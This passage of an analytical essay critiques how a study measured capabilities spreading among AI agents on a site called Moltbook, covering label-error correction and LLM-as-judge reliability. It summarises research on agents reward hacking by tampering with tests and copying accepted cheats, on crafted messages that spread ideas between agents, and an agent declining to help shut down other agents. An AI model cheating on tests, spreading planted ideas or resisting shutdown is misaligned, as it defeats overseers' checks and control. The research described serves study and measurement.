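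Suppose the patterns catch 90% of the agents that discuss a tier's capabilities and wrongly match 10% of those that don't. Correcting for these errors lowers the risky share from 20.6% to (0.206 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 13.3%, and its R0 from 1.26 to 1.15. It raises the dual-use share from 71.7% to 77.1%, and its R0 from 3.53 to about 4.4. The measured share for injection, 8.6%, is below the 10% that false matches alone would produce, so the best estimate is that no agents discussed it.

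Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* why the corrections go in opposite directions. The measured share is too high when few items truly belong to a category, because false matches outnumber misses, and too low when most items belong, because misses outnumber false matches. If the error rates are the same for every tier, the correction can't change the order of the tiers, but it can greatly change the gaps between them.

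There is little reason to expect equal error rates in the two tiers, because "trading" and "automation" are everyday words, while "GitHub" rarely means anything else. Suppose the patterns catch 95% of relevant agents in both tiers, but wrongly match 40% of the agents that never discussed a dual-use capability and only 5% of those that never discussed a benign one. The corrected R0s are then 2.36 for dual-use and 2.37 for benign, so the dual-use lead disappears. A false-match rate as high as 40% can arise because an agent needs only one false match to count. A pattern that wrongly matches one post in 200 will catch about 10% of agents that write 20 posts and 39% of those that write 100.

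This is why a team must measure error rates for the same unit that it counts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies automated checks on customer-transaction agents, estimates that when a check reports defects in one case in ten, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. It presents this range only as a rough illustration, because its sensitivity figure describes kinds of defect, not turns of a conversation. In another batch the check reported no defects, and the true rate cannot be recovered by correcting a count of zero.

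The correction also gives wrong results if errors are more common in the content that people see most, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026). A similar problem would arise on Moltbook because the most active agents would have the most false matches.

The judge's error rates are also estimates. Lee and colleagues calculate that in one case, for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, about 200 human-labelled examples would be needed to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Reusing one set of error rates for several models also requires assuming that the judge makes the same errors on each.

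*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of how to report such a correction. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. They estimated its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs with known labels, then used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs and included the uncertainty in both rates in the final intervals. They also state that none of the 164 pairs consisted of two human-written comments, and that applying the error rates to such pairs rests on a plausible but untested assumption.

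Correcting for labelling errors cannot correct the tiers themselves. Sensitivity and specificity require a right answer, which people can establish for a question such as whether a post mentions automation. If they disagree about whether automation is benign or dual-use because they define dual-use differently, there is no true label to measure errors against.

### How often labels change a conclusion

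In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of labeller changes a study's conclusion. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels, with various prompts, for 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets. One such task was identifying the political position of a text. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the result with a model's labels differed from the result with human labels, for example because a significant difference disappeared.

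The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Most errors were failures to detect a real difference. The risk was highest for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, where almost 70% of conclusions were wrong. It also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some classifications of ideology. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk.

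A researcher who wanted a particular answer could choose among the models and a few paraphrased prompts to produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and to reverse the direction of a real one in 68.3% of cases. Baumann and colleagues call this LLM hacking, although most of the danger they describe involves researchers who make one reasonable choice and never learn what results they would have got from the others.

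These rates don't transfer directly to the Moltbook study. Its tier shares are far apart and come from thousands of agents, so random labelling errors are unlikely to reverse their order. The study behind these rates tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. It also treats human labels as correct, and it can count a conclusion as changed when p moves from 0.04 to 0.06, though the evidence is almost the same. The closer parallel is with choices that shift many labels in one direction at once, such as assigning "automation" to a tier, which affects every agent using the word.

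Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions. A high kappa for the Moltbook tiers would therefore support the reliability of the tiers, but not of the ranking by R0. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the expected level, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

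### Experiments that control exposure

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy cheating from their teammates. Agents received programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade them to tamper with tests or write code for specific test inputs, but allowed them to stop and report the problem.

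This design makes the label much easier to apply than "risky". A submission counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by naming specific test inputs, adjusting a value against the rules or changing the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. A program flagged suspect submissions. Language models that were not told the experimental condition read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. These models upheld 78% of the flags in the first experiment and, after Vaid revised the program, at least 99% in the next six. The paper doesn't report comparing the models' judgements with people's.

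| What differed | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The shared record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", or only honest work | 94% | 4% |
| Researchers planted one accepted cheat in the record, or none | 96% | 44% |
| The planted cheat was still accepted, or an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Agents had earlier seen an accepted cheat, or an empty record, before a new problem | 70% | 32% |
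| In networks of 256 agents, at least one neighbour had cheated, or none had | 44% | 2% |

The top two rows show why it helps to control what agents see. In the comparison of 94% with 4%, live teams produced the record, so a record with only honest work would often come from a problem on which few agents cheat anyway. When Vaid planted the record, 44% of agents cheated with no cheat in view, and 96% did with a single accepted cheat in view. That 52-point difference is still large, but it is only a little over half the 90-point difference in the live teams. The network comparison may have the same weakness, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on one of its two problems.

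Vaid also found a case in which someone who saw only the agents' submissions could mistake the effect of shared instructions for cheating spreading between agents. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated before they could have seen anyone else do so, mainly because a sentence in their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The same mistake is possible with the Moltbook data, because operators' instructions are private.

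Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Even in a controlled experiment, the rate at which cheating spread differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the original cheat in most of the experiments.

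*Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), is the closest study to a controlled comparison of benign and harmful content. They wrote messages designed to make an agent adopt an idea and pass it on, improved them over many rounds of selection, and released them among small groups of agents. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, adopted the benign ideas and resisted the harmful ones.

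Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the chance that an infected agent infects another when they meet. If that chance is p, a message tends to spread exponentially when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. In one set of tests, agents that had copied the message into the file defining their identity infected 55% of the agents they met, so about two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected 17%, so they would need about six. Unlike the Moltbook R0, this measure can fall below the level needed for growth. On a local imitation of Moltbook, the team used the same methods but could not produce a message that kept spreading through posts alone, and they found no evidence of very successful spread on the real site.

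But the comparison between benign and harmful ideas also depends on the labels. Of the four ideologies compared, concern for whales and advocacy of AI welfare are labelled benign, while the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI are labelled harmful. In one test, an agent that had absorbed the AI welfare message declined to help a user shut down a group of outdated agents. Someone concerned about human control of AI might well call that refusal harmful. With only two ideologies in each tier, relabelling one could change the result considerably.

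### Checks for a study of spreading capabilities

The most useful addition to the Moltbook study would be a table showing how many agents mentioned each of the 47 capabilities and each pair of them. Readers could then see whether dual-use capabilities are generally popular or whether one or two common words account for most of the tier. Leaving out each capability in turn would show the same thing more simply. Comparing each capability's growth rate with that of the whole site would help separate fast-spreading subjects from common ones.

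To test the tiers, several people who had not seen the results could independently sort the capabilities using a written codebook. The team could then recalculate the ranking for every plausible assignment. If the sorters disagreed about ten capabilities, each between two tiers, a computer could check all 1,024 combinations in seconds. Finding that dual-use ranked first in 98% of them would be a strong result, while a figure of 55% would suggest that the ranking depended on how the capabilities were sorted.

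The team could also shuffle the labels among the 47 capabilities, keeping tiers of 29, 11 and 7, to see how often a random group of 11 reaches 71.7% of agents. If one very popular capability were enough to produce that share, it would fall in the group of 11 in about 23% of shuffles, and the dual-use result would be unremarkable however many agents were in the data.

To estimate error rates, people would need to read the full post histories of a few hundred agents and record which capabilities each one actually discussed. They should also record whether the agent recommended a capability, asked about it or warned against it. The sample should include matched and unmatched agents from every tier, and enough very active ones to show whether false matches accumulate. The team could then apply the corrected shares to each alternative assignment of the tiers and report the full range of rankings,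 leaving out R0 unless it had measured how long agents stay interested and whom they influence.
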